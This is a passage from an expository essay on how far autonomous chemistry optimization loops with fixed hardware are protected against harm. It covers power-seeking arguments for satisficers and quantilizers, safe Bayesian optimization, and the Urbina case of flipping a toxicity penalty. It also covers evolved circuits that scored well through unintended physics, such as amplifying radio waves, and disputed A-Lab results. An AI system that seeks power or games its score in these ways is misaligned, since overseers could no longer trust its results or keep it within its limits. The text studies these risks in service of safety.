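Alexander Turner, who is known for theorems about why optimal agents tend to seek power, argues that satisficers tend to seek it too. Suppose a robot can take a cherry, or go to another table and choose between an apple and a banana. It picks at random from whatever is good enough. If only one fruit is good enough, and each is equally likely to be that fruit, the robot will go to the other table two-thirds of the time. The average is the same if two fruits qualify, or all three. Turner's general result applies when the outcomes that require power contain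 n copies of those that do not. If any goal's utilities are reassigned among the outcomes in every possible way, at least n times as many of the resulting goals make the outcomes that require power more likely than the others as make them less likely.

The reactor has a version of this problem. Suppose two of the 96 conditions reach the 70% target, and the agent can also order any one of 50 catalogue items before running either. Two satisfactory plans then include no purchase, and 100 include one. An agent that chose among them at random would buy something 98% of the time, usually for no purpose. A satisficer that considered the cheapest plans first and stopped at one that worked would buy nothing. Satisficing therefore protects the laboratory from needless purchases only if the agent searches in a sensible order.

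The quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor, favors ordinary plans by the way it chooses. It takes a set of plans like those a human chemist might make, ranks them by expected score and picks at random from the top tenth. No plan can then become more than ten times as likely as it was in the original set. If one in 10,000 of the original plans involves taking someone else's equipment, the chance that the quantilizer chooses such a plan is at most 1 in 1,000. Turner points out that users would probably run it again until it produced something interesting. The method's safety would then depend on the share of interesting plans that are harmful, which could be much larger than the share of all plans that are harmful.

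A broad penalty on side effects might cover the free reactor next door, which the price list missed. But it is hard to define what counts as an effect, since every experiment uses electricity and makes waste. Drexler suggests that models trained on what people approve and disapprove of could pick out the effects that matter. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposes telling the machine to make ten paperclips without disturbing the world. The commenter argues that if the machine cannot understand the second half of that instruction, there is no reason to think it can understand the first. This is a fair point about understanding, but the objective has to include a measure of both, and disturbance is far harder to measure than the number of paperclips.

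### How much instrumental convergence predicts

Gallow argues that Bostrom moves too quickly from the claim that something would be useful to have to the claim that it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. Similarly, a second reactor would be useful to have, but ordering one may not increase the number of runs completed that week. Suppose placing the order takes one of the week's 12 slots and the second reactor arrives ten slots later. The first reactor completes ten runs in the meantime, and each reactor completes one in the last slot. That makes 12 runs, the same number as with no order.

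To test the thesis itself, Gallow imagines a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires and asks which acts become more likely in a given decision. For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour one and infinitely many favour the other, so any convergence must be a matter of probability. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires, and choosing acts that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources, though in particular decisions these may coincide with having more choices.

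Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is somewhat more sympathetic. Tarsney observes that Gallow's arguments show that the claim of convergence on power lacks support, not that it is false. His own model represents a choice as a finite tree of decisions and chance events, and draws the agent's utilities at random without favouring any outcome. He concludes that power is a convergent goal in a real but limited sense. Some options cannot be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants, and the thesis makes no prediction about those. A second reactor and a better detector might be such a pair, since one allows more runs and the other more certainty. Tarsney expects the thesis to predict better for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and a laboratory's equipment budget provides far less power than that.

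Both philosophers ask what can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown. A laboratory agent's goal is usually written down, so its designers can work out whether a particular purchase would help achieve it. The four points from a promptly delivered second reactor do not depend on any claim about most possible goals. The philosophers' doubts are still a reason not to assume that every capable laboratory agent would try to acquire more of everything.

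### Reversing a fixed objective

A fixed objective is a safeguard only while nobody changes it. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described a program that proposed new drug molecules. Its score rewarded predicted activity against a disease and penalized predicted toxicity. For a conference on the misuse of science, they turned the penalty into a reward. Within hours the program had proposed thousands of molecules it predicted would be highly toxic, none of which the researchers made.

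Unlike the paperclip maker, the program did not resist the change. A chemist can therefore correct a badly chosen objective, but anyone with access to the code can also replace a good one. The change need not be malicious. If a manager replaced the yield of the next run with the best yield by the end of the year, equipment that the software had previously ignored would become useful for meeting its objective.

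Reversing the penalty gave Urbina's program no new actions. It could still only describe molecules, and someone would have had to make them.

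## What it means to output only settings for fixed hardware

Like Urbina's program, the flow reactor's software outputs only a description, in this case a solvent, a temperature and an amount of catalyst. But here machines carry out the description without waiting for a person, so how much the loop can affect the world depends on what the machines do with the three settings.

### From three settings to one yield

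Suppose the software chooses the third solvent, 100 °C and 2% catalyst. The control program first calculates the pump speeds. The tube holds 5 ml and the chemist has fixed the reaction time at 10 minutes, so the pumps together must deliver 0.5 ml a minute. One bottle contains the starting material at 0.4 moles per litre, and another contains the catalyst at 0.02 moles per litre. The chemist wants 0.2 moles per litre of starting material in the tube, so the catalyst must be at 2% of that, or 0.004 moles per litre. The first pump therefore runs at 0.25 ml a minute and the second at 0.1 ml a minute, and a third adds plain solvent at the remaining 0.15 ml a minute.

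A valve connects the pumps to the bottles made up with the third solvent. The heater's controller keeps comparing the tube's temperature with 100 °C and adjusts the power until they match. Another valve then sends a small sample to a chromatograph, an instrument that separates the compounds and records a peak for each. The size of the product's peak gives the yield. Mistakes at this stage go straight back to the optimizer, and *Open-Source Chromatographic Data Analysis for Reaction Optimization and Screening* warns that overlapping peaks can cause them.

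In *Autonomous optimisation of biocatalytic reactions*, Takle, Cosgrove and Clayton (2025) built a very similar system, in which an enzyme makes a compound of a type common in drugs. Their code controlled three pumps, a 16-port valve, a heating jacket, a sampling valve and a chromatograph. The optimizer could choose among four solvents and vary the temperature, reaction time, concentration and reagent ratio. After 31 hours of experiments, they had a process with a 94% yield.

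The list of variables is the first limit on such a loop. A mechanical regulator held the pressure in this reactor at 8 bar, and the optimizer could not change it because pressure was not one of its variables. People also set the range of each variable. Takle and colleagues capped the temperature at 60 °C to stay below the enzyme's thermal limit. Before the campaign, they ran the harshest combination the optimizer could request, with every variable at its maximum, for three hours in each solvent, then repeated the cycle, and found that the enzyme survived.

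Between the optimizer and the instruments there is usually a layer of control software, such as the supervisory system in *Autonomous Multi‐Step and Multi‐Objective Optimization Facilitated by Real‐Time Process Analytics*. It has commands only for the instruments connected to it, and it can refuse a value that is out of range. It should report the refusal. If it quietly replaced 150 °C with 140 °C, the optimizer would record the yield against the wrong temperature. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a stricter version, which simulates each procedure first and rejects it if it would overfill a container or mix incompatible chemicals. (An agent that writes its own commands needs permission checks to do some of the work that a fixed list of variables does here.)

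The hardware has its own limits. The reactors in *Parallel multi-droplet platform for reaction kinetics and optimization* are designed for temperatures of 0 to 200 °C and pressures up to 20 atmospheres. An interlock, such as a switch that cuts the heater's power above a certain temperature, can work even if the software fails. But *Rise of the Robochemist* (2025) cautions that conventional automation still needs people to set it up and supervise it, and cannot remove all the risk.

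People also refill the bottles. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, describe manual restocking and maintenance even at the highest level of hardware automation. The loop can't continue unless someone supplies fresh reagents. The settings alone also don't determine what happens, because the same three settings will start a different reaction if someone fills a bottle with the wrong chemical.

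### Counting the loop's choices

One way to measure how tightly all this restricts the loop is empowerment, the amount of information an agent can send through its actions into its own later observations. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as

empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the action and S is what the agent's sensors register afterwards. I(A; S) is their mutual information, or how much one learns on average about either by observing the other, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions at random. The measure concerns what an agent could do and does not assume that the agent tries to increase it.

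If every action has one definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a yes-or-no choice gives ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The flow reactor has 96 settings, so its empowerment is at most ln 96 ≈ 4.56 nats per run. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an upper bound for several steps, equal to the number of steps times the logarithm of the number of actions. For 20 runs the bound is 91.3 nats, or about 4 × 10³⁹ possible sequences of settings.

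Empowerment is usually lower than the number of settings alone would allow. Salge and colleagues describe an agent in a maze that can move in four directions or stay still. It has 3,125 sequences of five moves, but many end on the same square, so it can reach only 11 to 46 squares, depending on where it starts. The reactor loses information in a similar way because the loop observes only the yield. If the detector could distinguish ten levels of yield, empowerment could not exceed ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats per run, however many settings there were.

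Empowerment measures how many choices the agent can distinguish, not how they affect anyone else, so over a long enough period it reflects equipment much better than danger. A 97th option raises the limit for one run by about 0.01 nats, whether it sets the heater to a harmless 50 °C or empties the waste drum onto the floor. Ordering a second reactor also adds about 0.01 nats to a single run, but it makes a large difference over the week, because 12 runs allow at most 54.8 nats and 20 runs allow 91.3.

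Empowerment also leaves out whatever the agent cannot observe. In another example from Salge and colleagues, an agent can push a box around a grid, but this adds nothing to its empowerment if it cannot sense the box. The loop likewise affects the flow reactor's waste drum without sensing it, so a sensor in the drum could raise the loop's empowerment without changing what the loop does to the waste.

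An agent with a high score may still lack useful options. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the most empowering interface can be one that gives wide influence over things irrelevant to every goal its user might have. For example, if the loop could set and detect the colour of a lamp with 1,000 distinguishable colours, the lamp would add as much as 6.9 nats per run. That is more than all 96 settings provide, but it would not improve the yield.

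### Accidents inside the permitted ranges

A loop with only 96 settings can still cause side effects, as the waste drum shows, and some are dangerous. Experiments with evolved circuits showed that a search can sometimes use physical properties of fixed hardware that the designers overlooked, but most laboratory accidents have much more ordinary causes.

Most reactions go faster as they get hotter, so if a reaction produces heat faster than the reactor loses it, the mixture warms and the reaction speeds up further. Chemists call this thermal runaway. *Continuous-flow-enabled intensification in nitration processes* reports that the nitration of phenol releases 121 kJ per mole. A litre of a typical organic solvent needs about 2 kJ to warm by 1 °C, so a solution with one mole per litre would warm by about 60 °C if no heat escaped. A run set to 80 °C could then reach 140 °C. By the rule of thumb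 that rates double with every 10 °C, an unwanted reaction such as the decomposition of the product would go 64 times as fast at 140 °C as at 80 °C.

Narrow tubes make this less likely. A tube 1 mm across has about 67 times as much wall per millilitre as a round flask 10 cm across, so it loses heat much more easily. The amounts are also often tiny. Each experiment in *Leveraging an intelligent slug flow platform for self-optimization of reaction systems* uses 300 microlitres of mixture. At one mole per litre, even a reaction as exothermic as the nitration of phenol would release only 36 joules, enough to warm a teaspoon of water by less than 2 °C. Tobias and Wahab also expect small quantities to limit the scale of most chemical incidents.

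A low temperature setting can also block the tube, because a product that stays dissolved at 100 °C may crystallize at 40 °C. The pump keeps running, and the pressure rises until a safety device stops the pump or something leaks. *Automating multistep flow synthesis* recommends that the control system monitor and respond to the pressure. The optimizer would receive only a poor yield or no reading. Because it optimizes one run at a time, it does not account for the later runs that a blocked tube would spoil.

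In the campaign by Takle and colleagues, the objective left out a hazard that the researchers knew about. One of their four solvents was dioxane, which they particularly hoped to replace because it carries significant health risks. But their formula for scoring a run included only the amounts of product and impurity. Dioxane converted all the starting material, though with a lot of impurity, and a greener solvent gave the best score. If dioxane had produced less impurity, the optimizer could have recommended it. The loop's experiments in dioxane also produced dioxane waste, regardless of the final recommendation.

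Laboratories with mobile robots have further hazards that depend little on the chosen settings. *PREVENT* (2025) lists spills, broken glassware and contaminated gloves, and notes that a mobile robot's usual sensors can miss a small vial in its path.

### Constraints known beforehand

The simplest remedy is to forbid dangerous combinations of settings before the campaign begins. Hickman, Aldeghi and colleagues (2022) write in *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications* that most optimizers assume every combination of the listed settings is available. Their software lets the chemist supply a constraint function, a short piece of code that takes a combination of settings and returns "feasible" or "infeasible".

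One example is the rule that a reaction should stay below the boiling point of its solvent, which is 100 °C for water and 66 °C for tetrahydrofuran. Suppose the flow reactor had no pressure regulator and the chemist supplied these two solvents and two others that boil above 140 °C. Under the rule, reactions in water could run at 40, 60 or 80 °C, those in tetrahydrofuran at 40 or 60 °C, and those in the other two solvents at all six temperatures. That leaves 17 combinations of solvent and temperature, or 68 conditions with the four amounts of catalyst. The rule removes every boiling mixture but lowers the limit on empowerment only from 4.56 to 4.22 nats.

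The software applies the constraint when it looks for the highest-scoring experiment. It draws candidates at random, discards the infeasible ones, then improves the rest in small steps, stopping any that would cross the boundary. This is a hard constraint, so the optimizer never proposes a forbidden run. A soft constraint only lowers the scores of doubtful candidates, and a high enough predicted yield can outweigh that penalty.

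*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) calls safety with known constraints straightforward, since the software can check a setting before running it. The difficulty for the chemist is knowing where to set the limit. The review of nitration describes one method, in which the chemist heats a sample until it begins to release heat, then subtracts a margin of 30 to 100 °C from that temperature. If the release begins at 200 °C, the limit is between 100 and 170 °C, so whether the flow reactor may run at 140 °C depends on how cautious the chemist is.

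### Constraints learned from failures

Often nobody knows in advance which settings are feasible. A molecule may prove impossible to make, or a film too fragile to measure. *Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) studied optimizers that learn such constraints during the campaign. The optimizer fits its usual surrogate model to the successful experiments. It also fits a classifier to the record of successes and failures, and uses it to estimate the probability that each untested candidate is feasible.

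The researchers tried three ways of combining the two models. The optimizer can multiply the acquisition score by the probability of success, consider only candidates whose probability exceeds a threshold, or take a weighted average of score and probability, with more weight on the probability as failures accumulate. They tested versions with different degrees of caution, along with several simpler methods for comparison, and ran each of the 11 strategies 100 times on every test problem.

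Two of the problems came from real chemistry, though the optimizers searched stored data instead of running new experiments. One used a library of 1,276 possible perovskites, materials for solar cells, of which only 111 were stable and 7 met both of the researchers' targets. The other used a library of 270 possible cancer drugs that block a kinase enzyme. Chemists had tried to make only 96 of these, so a model predicted the rest.

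| Library and strategy | Share tested before success | Share of tests that failed | Approximate number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perovskites, classifier ignored | 8.9% | 86.9% | 99 |
| Perovskites, 50% threshold | 4.1% | 74.8% | 39 |
| Kinase drugs, classifier ignored | 7.6% | 32.8% | 7 |
| Kinase drugs, 80% threshold | 16.2% | 19.9% | 9 |

The last column is the product of the averages. For the perovskites, the classifier avoided about 60 failed tests. The paper reports about 180, apparently because it applies the lower failure rate to the whole library instead of the part each strategy tested. For the kinase drugs, the cautious strategy failed less often but needed so many more tests that it had slightly more failures in total. A laboratory where each accident matters should therefore look at the number of failures as well as the rate.

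This approach can learn only if some experiments fail. Hickman and colleagues assume that violations are "inconvenient rather than catastrophic", and they count preparing dangerous substances among the most inconvenient. For such cases they recommend a threshold near 80%, but a candidate at that threshold still has a one-in-five chance of failing. If all 20 runs of the flow reactor were at that threshold and their outcomes were independent, the chance of completing the campaign without a failure would be about 1%.

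### Testing only what should be safe

Researchers developed safe Bayesian optimization for hazards that must not happen even once. The best-known method is SafeOpt (Sui and colleagues, 2015). It needs a measurable safety quantity, a threshold h that this quantity must not fall below, and at least one setting already known to be safe. In the original version, the safety quantity is the objective itself, but later versions allow safety quantities separate from the objective.

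For the flow reactor, the safety quantity could be the gap between the hottest point in the tube and the temperature at which the mixture starts to decompose. Suppose the gap must be at least 20 °C, and the chemist knows that 80 °C is a safe setting. After a run at that setting, the model predicts a gap of 80 °C with a standard deviation σ of 4 °C. SafeOpt calculates a lower bound by subtracting βσ from the prediction, where β is a scaling factor. With β = 2, the lower bound is 72 °C.

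The method also needs a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the safety quantity can change. Suppose the gap shrinks by at most 1.5 °C for each degree on the heater. At 100 °C the gap must then be at least 72 − 1.5 × 20 = 42 °C, so that setting counts as safe. At 120 °C the gap is only guaranteed to be at least 12 °C, so the software may not try that setting yet. If a run at 100 °C leads to a prediction of 59 °C with the same standard deviation, the new lower bound there is 51 °C. The guaranteed gap at 120 °C then rises to 21 °C, and the software may try that setting.

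SafeOpt considers settings in the safe set that might be the best or might help enlarge the set, and runs the one with the most uncertain prediction. The set can expand only from the settings it starts with. *BOATS* (2024), which applies SafeOpt to unstable combustion, notes that the method can miss a safe region cut off from the starting set by unsafe settings.

The guarantee depends on β. If the correct value in the example were 8, the first lower bound would be 48 and the guarantee for 100 °C would be only 18, so running at 100 °C would have been premature. The theory gives a formula for β, but its values tend to be so large that the optimizer hardly explores. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that all the implementations they knew of instead used a convenient constant, such as 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee. To test how much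 this matters, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on the same function with each of three choices of β.

| How the software sets β | Runs that broke the safety limit |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Calculated from the correct norm | 0 |
| Calculated from a norm that is too small | 1,338 |

The norm in the table measures how large and how sharply varying a function is, relative to the kernel. The first repair proposed by Fiedler and colleagues, Real-β-SafeOpt, calculates β from a newer, less conservative formula. But that formula requires an upper limit on the norm of a function nobody has measured yet. When they gave the software a norm of 2.5, which was too small, 13% of the runs were unsafe, although the settings were meant to allow at most 1%. A very high limit avoids this but can leave the optimizer stuck near its starting point. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications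 for control*, their 2025 follow-up, concludes that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of algorithms that rely on such a limit.

The second repair, called LoSBO, removes the model from the safety calculation. It takes the latest reading and subtracts the largest possible measurement error and the largest drop allowed by L, the maximum rate of change. With a reading of 80, an error of at most 5 and a drop of at most 30, the guarantee for 100 °C is 80 − 5 − 30 = 45. If L and the error limit are right, no unsafe run can occur, however poor the model is. Engineers can usually judge a maximum rate of change more easily than an abstract norm. Thermal runaway is a hard case, though, because near its onset a few extra degrees on the heater can make the temperature in the tube jump, so a value of L based on calmer conditions would be too small.

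Other groups have tried to get better bounds without fixing β by hand. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) and *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) derive them with the scenario approach, which bases a guarantee on a set of sampled cases. Both still need a safe starting point. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) tested a different method on a flow-reactor problem with temperatures from 140 to 200 °C. This method kept violations within the target at every noise level, while SafeOpt did so only when the noise was high enough. In that test, "unsafe" referred to poor selectivity rather than a risk of injury.

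A more traditional solution is to have an ordinary controller regulate the dangerous quantity. In *ECCBO* (2024), the optimizer of a model reactor chooses a target concentration for a by-product, up to the permitted limit, rather than a temperature. A controller then continuously adjusts the temperature to hold that target. The optimizer settled at the limit and never set a target above it, whereas ordinary constrained optimization had often operated the same reactor far outside its safe range.

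A fixed β may still be better than nothing for those who cannot meet SafeOpt's assumptions. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization* says that such shortcuts can produce usefully cautious behaviour, and Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge the method's reported successes. But even a perfect guarantee covers only the quantity the sensors measure. A reactor that monitors the gap to decomposition could still release a toxic gas if it has no gas detector.

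### Temperatures, molecules and DNA

How much protection a list of settings gives also depends on what the settings describe. In the flow reactor, they describe how to treat chemicals that people have already chosen and bottled, so the worst outcome is limited to what those chemicals can do at the temperatures the optimizer can set. In a molecular search, the settings describe the substance itself. The optimizer is just as restricted, because it can choose only from a defined set, but some substances in that set may be poisonous.

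The objective may not distinguish harmful compounds from harmless ones. The perovskite search in *Anubis* counted a compound as feasible if it was stable, whether or not it was toxic. Some closed loops also make the molecules they propose. Tobias and Wahab describe a platform from the Jensen laboratory at MIT that designs molecules, synthesizes them and measures properties such as the colour of light they absorb. Such a loop could make a harmful compound because it had the right colour, without any change to the objective.

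DNA sequences are harder to check than reactor settings. Each position in a sequence can hold one of four letters, so there are more possible 66-letter sequences than ways to choose conditions for all 20 runs of the flow reactor. A chemist can read through 96 conditions in a few minutes, but nobody could read through all the sequences. The danger doesn't depend on the number of possibilities, since a list of just two sequences would be dangerous if one of them encoded a toxin. Small quantities also offer less protection. Tobias and Wahab point out that organisms replicate, so the amount that escapes from a laboratory may not limit the harm.

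Takle and colleagues could check their whole range by testing the harshest combination of settings, since an enzyme that survives the highest temperature will probably survive a lower one. Sequences can't be ordered from mild to harsh, and changing a few letters can change what a protein does, so a safe result for one sequence is weak evidence about similar sequences. Tobias and Wahab want a responsible person to approve every experimental plan before it runs, including the sequences of any biological molecules and the identity of any strains.

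## When fixed hardware offers a search more than its designers intended

A chemist can learn everything the software can request by reading the flow reactor's 96 conditions, but not everything it can use, as two experiments at the University of Sussex demonstrated. In both, a search algorithm could only set switches on a fixed device, yet some of its best results depended on physical effects that nobody had planned for.

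Both experiments used an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with a population of random switch settings, tries each one on the real device and scores the result. It then copies, combines and slightly alters the settings, favouring those with high scores, and repeats this for many generations. Unlike Bayesian optimization, it has no surrogate model to predict what a setting will do.

### A circuit that told two tones apart

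In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a reconfigurable chip, a grid of small logic units called cells whose functions and connections software can change. The search could use a 10 × 10 corner of the grid, and a string of 1,800 bits specified the corner's entire configuration. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

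Telling the tones apart is easy for a circuit with a clock, but Thompson supplied neither a clock nor any timing components. The cells respond in a few nanoseconds, while each cycle of the tones lasts about 100,000 times longer. Many people thought the task was impossible.

The population had 50 circuits. Each circuit received ten half-second bursts, five of each tone in random order, while an integrator added up its output voltage. The score was the difference between the average integrator readings for the two tones. Each test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best circuit was more or less copying its input, and by about generation 4,100, the last stray spikes had disappeared from the output.

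The finished circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells. Thompson found them with a program that held one cell after another at a constant value and released it if the score fell. Some of the cells that had to stay active had no connected path to the circuit's output. Holding one of them constant severely degraded the circuit, even though that cell's output was connected to nothing. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

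He had been able to let the search run freely because no combination of the 1,800 bits could damage the chip. That guarantee held throughout, but it did not cover how logic cells behave when software connects them in loops that a digital designer would avoid. The cells are really small amplifiers, and the search used them as amplifiers.

Thompson's circuit tolerated more temperature variation than retellings often suggest. The chip was at about 31 °C during the search, give or take 5 °C, and Thompson found that the circuit worked perfectly over that whole range. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening all the windows on a breezy evening, the output for the low tone flickered to the wrong voltage for a small fraction of the time. Heating the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb had the same effect on the output for the high tone. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) nevertheless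 reports that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory.

Moving the circuit to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new location, and the search restored perfect performance after 100 more generations, or about seven hours of testing. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021) provides an open-source platform for repeating such experiments and describes two more analogue circuits evolved on it.

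### The evolved radio

The second experiment used a board of electronic switches that could connect ten transistors in almost any arrangement. Layzell, who designed the board, counted about 1,500 switches and 10⁴²⁰ possible circuits (*The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, 1998). He set the search to build an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls steadily, in this case 25,000 times a second (Bird and Layzell, *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, 2002). Engineers normally set the frequency with a capacitor. Layzell provided none, because Thompson's circuit had suggested that a search could use the tiny stray capacitances in the hardware instead.

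Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, and when Layzell rewarded only oscillation the search had nothing to improve on. He therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise, and added a bonus for a steady signal near the target frequency:

score = a + k (f_min / f_max)(f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output and f is its frequency, both averaged over 20 readings taken within 2 milliseconds. The lowest and highest of the 20 frequencies are f_min and f_max, and k is a constant. A 20 kHz signal whose frequency varied by 10% during the sample would still get 72% of the full bonus. The bonus applied only above 60 Hz so that the researchers would not mistake the 50 Hz hum of British mains wiring for oscillation.

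The experimenters had foreseen one outside signal, but not the radio waves from nearby computers. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed a weak output of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were amplifying the radio waves, which happened to be steady enough over 2 milliseconds to score well.

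A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The printed copper tracks on the board served as the aerial. They led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. Bird and Layzell confirmed this by showing that the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close to the circuit and fell again if that person was earthed.

The circuit did exactly what the formula rewarded, and the formula did not specify where a signal had to come from. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) said that the circuit "cheated". In the same article, Jason Lohn, who led NASA's work on evolved hardware, recalled experiments with faulty wiring in which repairing the wire often killed off the most promising circuits.

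Other circuits on Layzell's board came to depend on equipment around it. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In another test, the search had to use two transistors to build a NOT gate, which gives a high output for a low input. It tried up to 100,000 circuits before it found a workable prototype, then brought that prototype close to perfect in about 50 generations. The final circuit did not use the ground connection Layzell had provided. It was grounded only through the oscilloscope he was using to watch it, and it stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope.

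### What a list of settings leaves out

The list of switch positions was complete, and every circuit used only positions on it. But the list did not describe the physical effects of a setting, which depend on everything coupled to the device. Here that included an oscilloscope, a soldering iron and several computers. The search could exploit any of these without any information about them, by trying a setting that happened to use one and recording a higher score. A loop can therefore come to depend on an effect for which its model has no variable.

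The causal diagrams used earlier to rule out incentives could be missing arrows. Nobody drawing a diagram of Layzell's board in advance would have included an arrow from the computers to the output. The claim that none of the flow reactor's settings can lead to a second reactor is also a claim about the world, and it could be wrong.

There are good reasons to think this was not resource acquisition. The circuits only received radio signals, and the switches did not change what the computers emitted, so the search gained the use of a signal but no control over its source. Each new configuration replaced the last, so nothing accumulated, and the search ended with the same 1,500 switches and ten transistors it had started with.

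An older device came closer to accumulating resources. In 1958 the cyberneticist Gordon Pask put platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, where iron threads grew along the paths of greatest current. He rewarded useful behaviour by increasing the current supply, which let the threads grow further. The reward was therefore a resource, although a person decided when to supply it. In about half a day Pask trained the dish to distinguish tones of 50 and 100 Hz. Bird and Layzell consider it the only earlier device to have built its own sensor in this way.

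The searches also needed a score that rose in small steps. Thompson's earlier attempts failed when the score depended only on whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, and Layzell had to reward noise to get started. Buying a reactor offers no such steps, because a chain of physical accidents that went halfway towards placing an order would not raise the yield. A search without a model would therefore not favour keeping the first half.

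### How much room a chemistry loop has

Bird and Layzell name three conditions under which a device can develop a sensor nobody designed. It must exist in the physical world, its parts must have no fixed roles, and those parts must be sensitive to many influences. The flow reactor clearly meets only the first and third. Its chemicals respond to light, moisture and traces of metal as well as to heat, but the pumps have a fixed role, and the heater's controller corrects disturbances. The reactor's software also has far fewer options and attempts.

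| Search | Possible settings | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson's tone circuit | About 10⁵⁴² | About 250,000 |
| Layzell's two-transistor gate | About 10⁷⁷ | About 100,000 |
| Catalyst search at ETH Zurich | More than 20 million | 144 |
| Flow reactor | 96 | 20 |

At 12 runs a week, the flow reactor would need about 400 years to match Thompson's number of trials, so it has no realistic chance of arriving at something like the radio through thousands of small improvements.

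If one of the 96 conditions already contains a flaw, however, the loop can find it in a single run. Suppose the best true yield is 70%, but in one solvent a by-product reaches the detector with the product and adds 15 points to the reading. A condition in that solvent that really yields 60% will read 75%, and the loop will report it as the best. The surrogate model's predictions for similar conditions will also rise, so the loop will use more of its 20 runs on the same solvent.

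Thompson had this problem on a much smaller scale. His integrator's readings for the two tones differed by about 0.7% even when a circuit passed its input straight to its output. This small difference gave these useless circuits a positive score, and the search could not get past them until he removed it by calibration.

The oscilloscope has a plausible chemical counterpart too. If each sample waits in a warm valve before analysis, the reaction may continue there, and the loop will favour conditions that benefit from the wait. The measured yield would be genuine, but a chemist who scaled up the process without the valve would not get it. Checking the highest-scoring conditions on a second reactor with a different detector should expose both kinds of error. Thompson similarly planned to score each of his circuits on about ten chips at once, taken from different batches and held at different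 temperatures.

Laboratory loops that test many candidates or set many low-level controls have the most opportunity to exploit effects their designers did not intend. If the drug-screening robot Eve uses a test that measures light, a compound that glows by itself may look active, and a large library is more likely to include one. A loop that applied voltages directly to a material would be closer to the Sussex experiments. *Evolution in Materio* describes a search that configured a liquid-crystal display to distinguish tones of 100 Hz and 5 kHz. When the researchers reloaded a successful configuration, it failed, and the behaviour returned only after two or three more generations. The display's response presumably depended on its recent history as well as its settings.

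### The A-Lab's disputed successes

A loop can also record false successes when no unplanned physics is involved. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) claimed that the A-Lab at Berkeley had made 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days, with almost no human involvement. Robots mixed and heated powders, then measured how the product scattered X-rays. Software compared the pattern with the one expected for the target, decided whether the synthesis had worked, and adjusted the recipe if it had not.

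Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. They thought about two-thirds were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions at random, rather than each having its own, as predicted. X-rays may not distinguish the two arrangements if the elements have similar numbers of electrons. Other X-ray patterns fitted mixtures of known substances better than they fitted the target. They argued that a claim to a new material has to rule out such explanations, and that automated fitting of X-ray patterns was not yet reliable enough.

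As far as anyone has shown, the A-Lab's furnaces and X-ray instrument worked as intended. The dispute is about whether its software scored the X-ray patterns correctly. The radio circuits produced a real signal, which the instruments measured, but it came from an unexpected source. Shielding the A-Lab from its surroundings would not have helped, and better analysis of the waveform over 2 milliseconds might not have revealed that the circuits were acting as radios.

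Repeated attempts can still raise the chance of a false success. Suppose a failed synthesis has a 5% chance of passing as a success. If the laboratory tries five recipes for a target it cannot make, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. A loop that stops at the first pass will record that failed synthesis as its result.

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied to early criticism in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he accepted that a human could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. A formal correction followed in January 2026, according to *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026). In this *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound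 because it had been in the training data by mistake. After analysing the other 40 by hand, they upheld 36 and classed four as inconclusive. Reviewers checked this new analysis.

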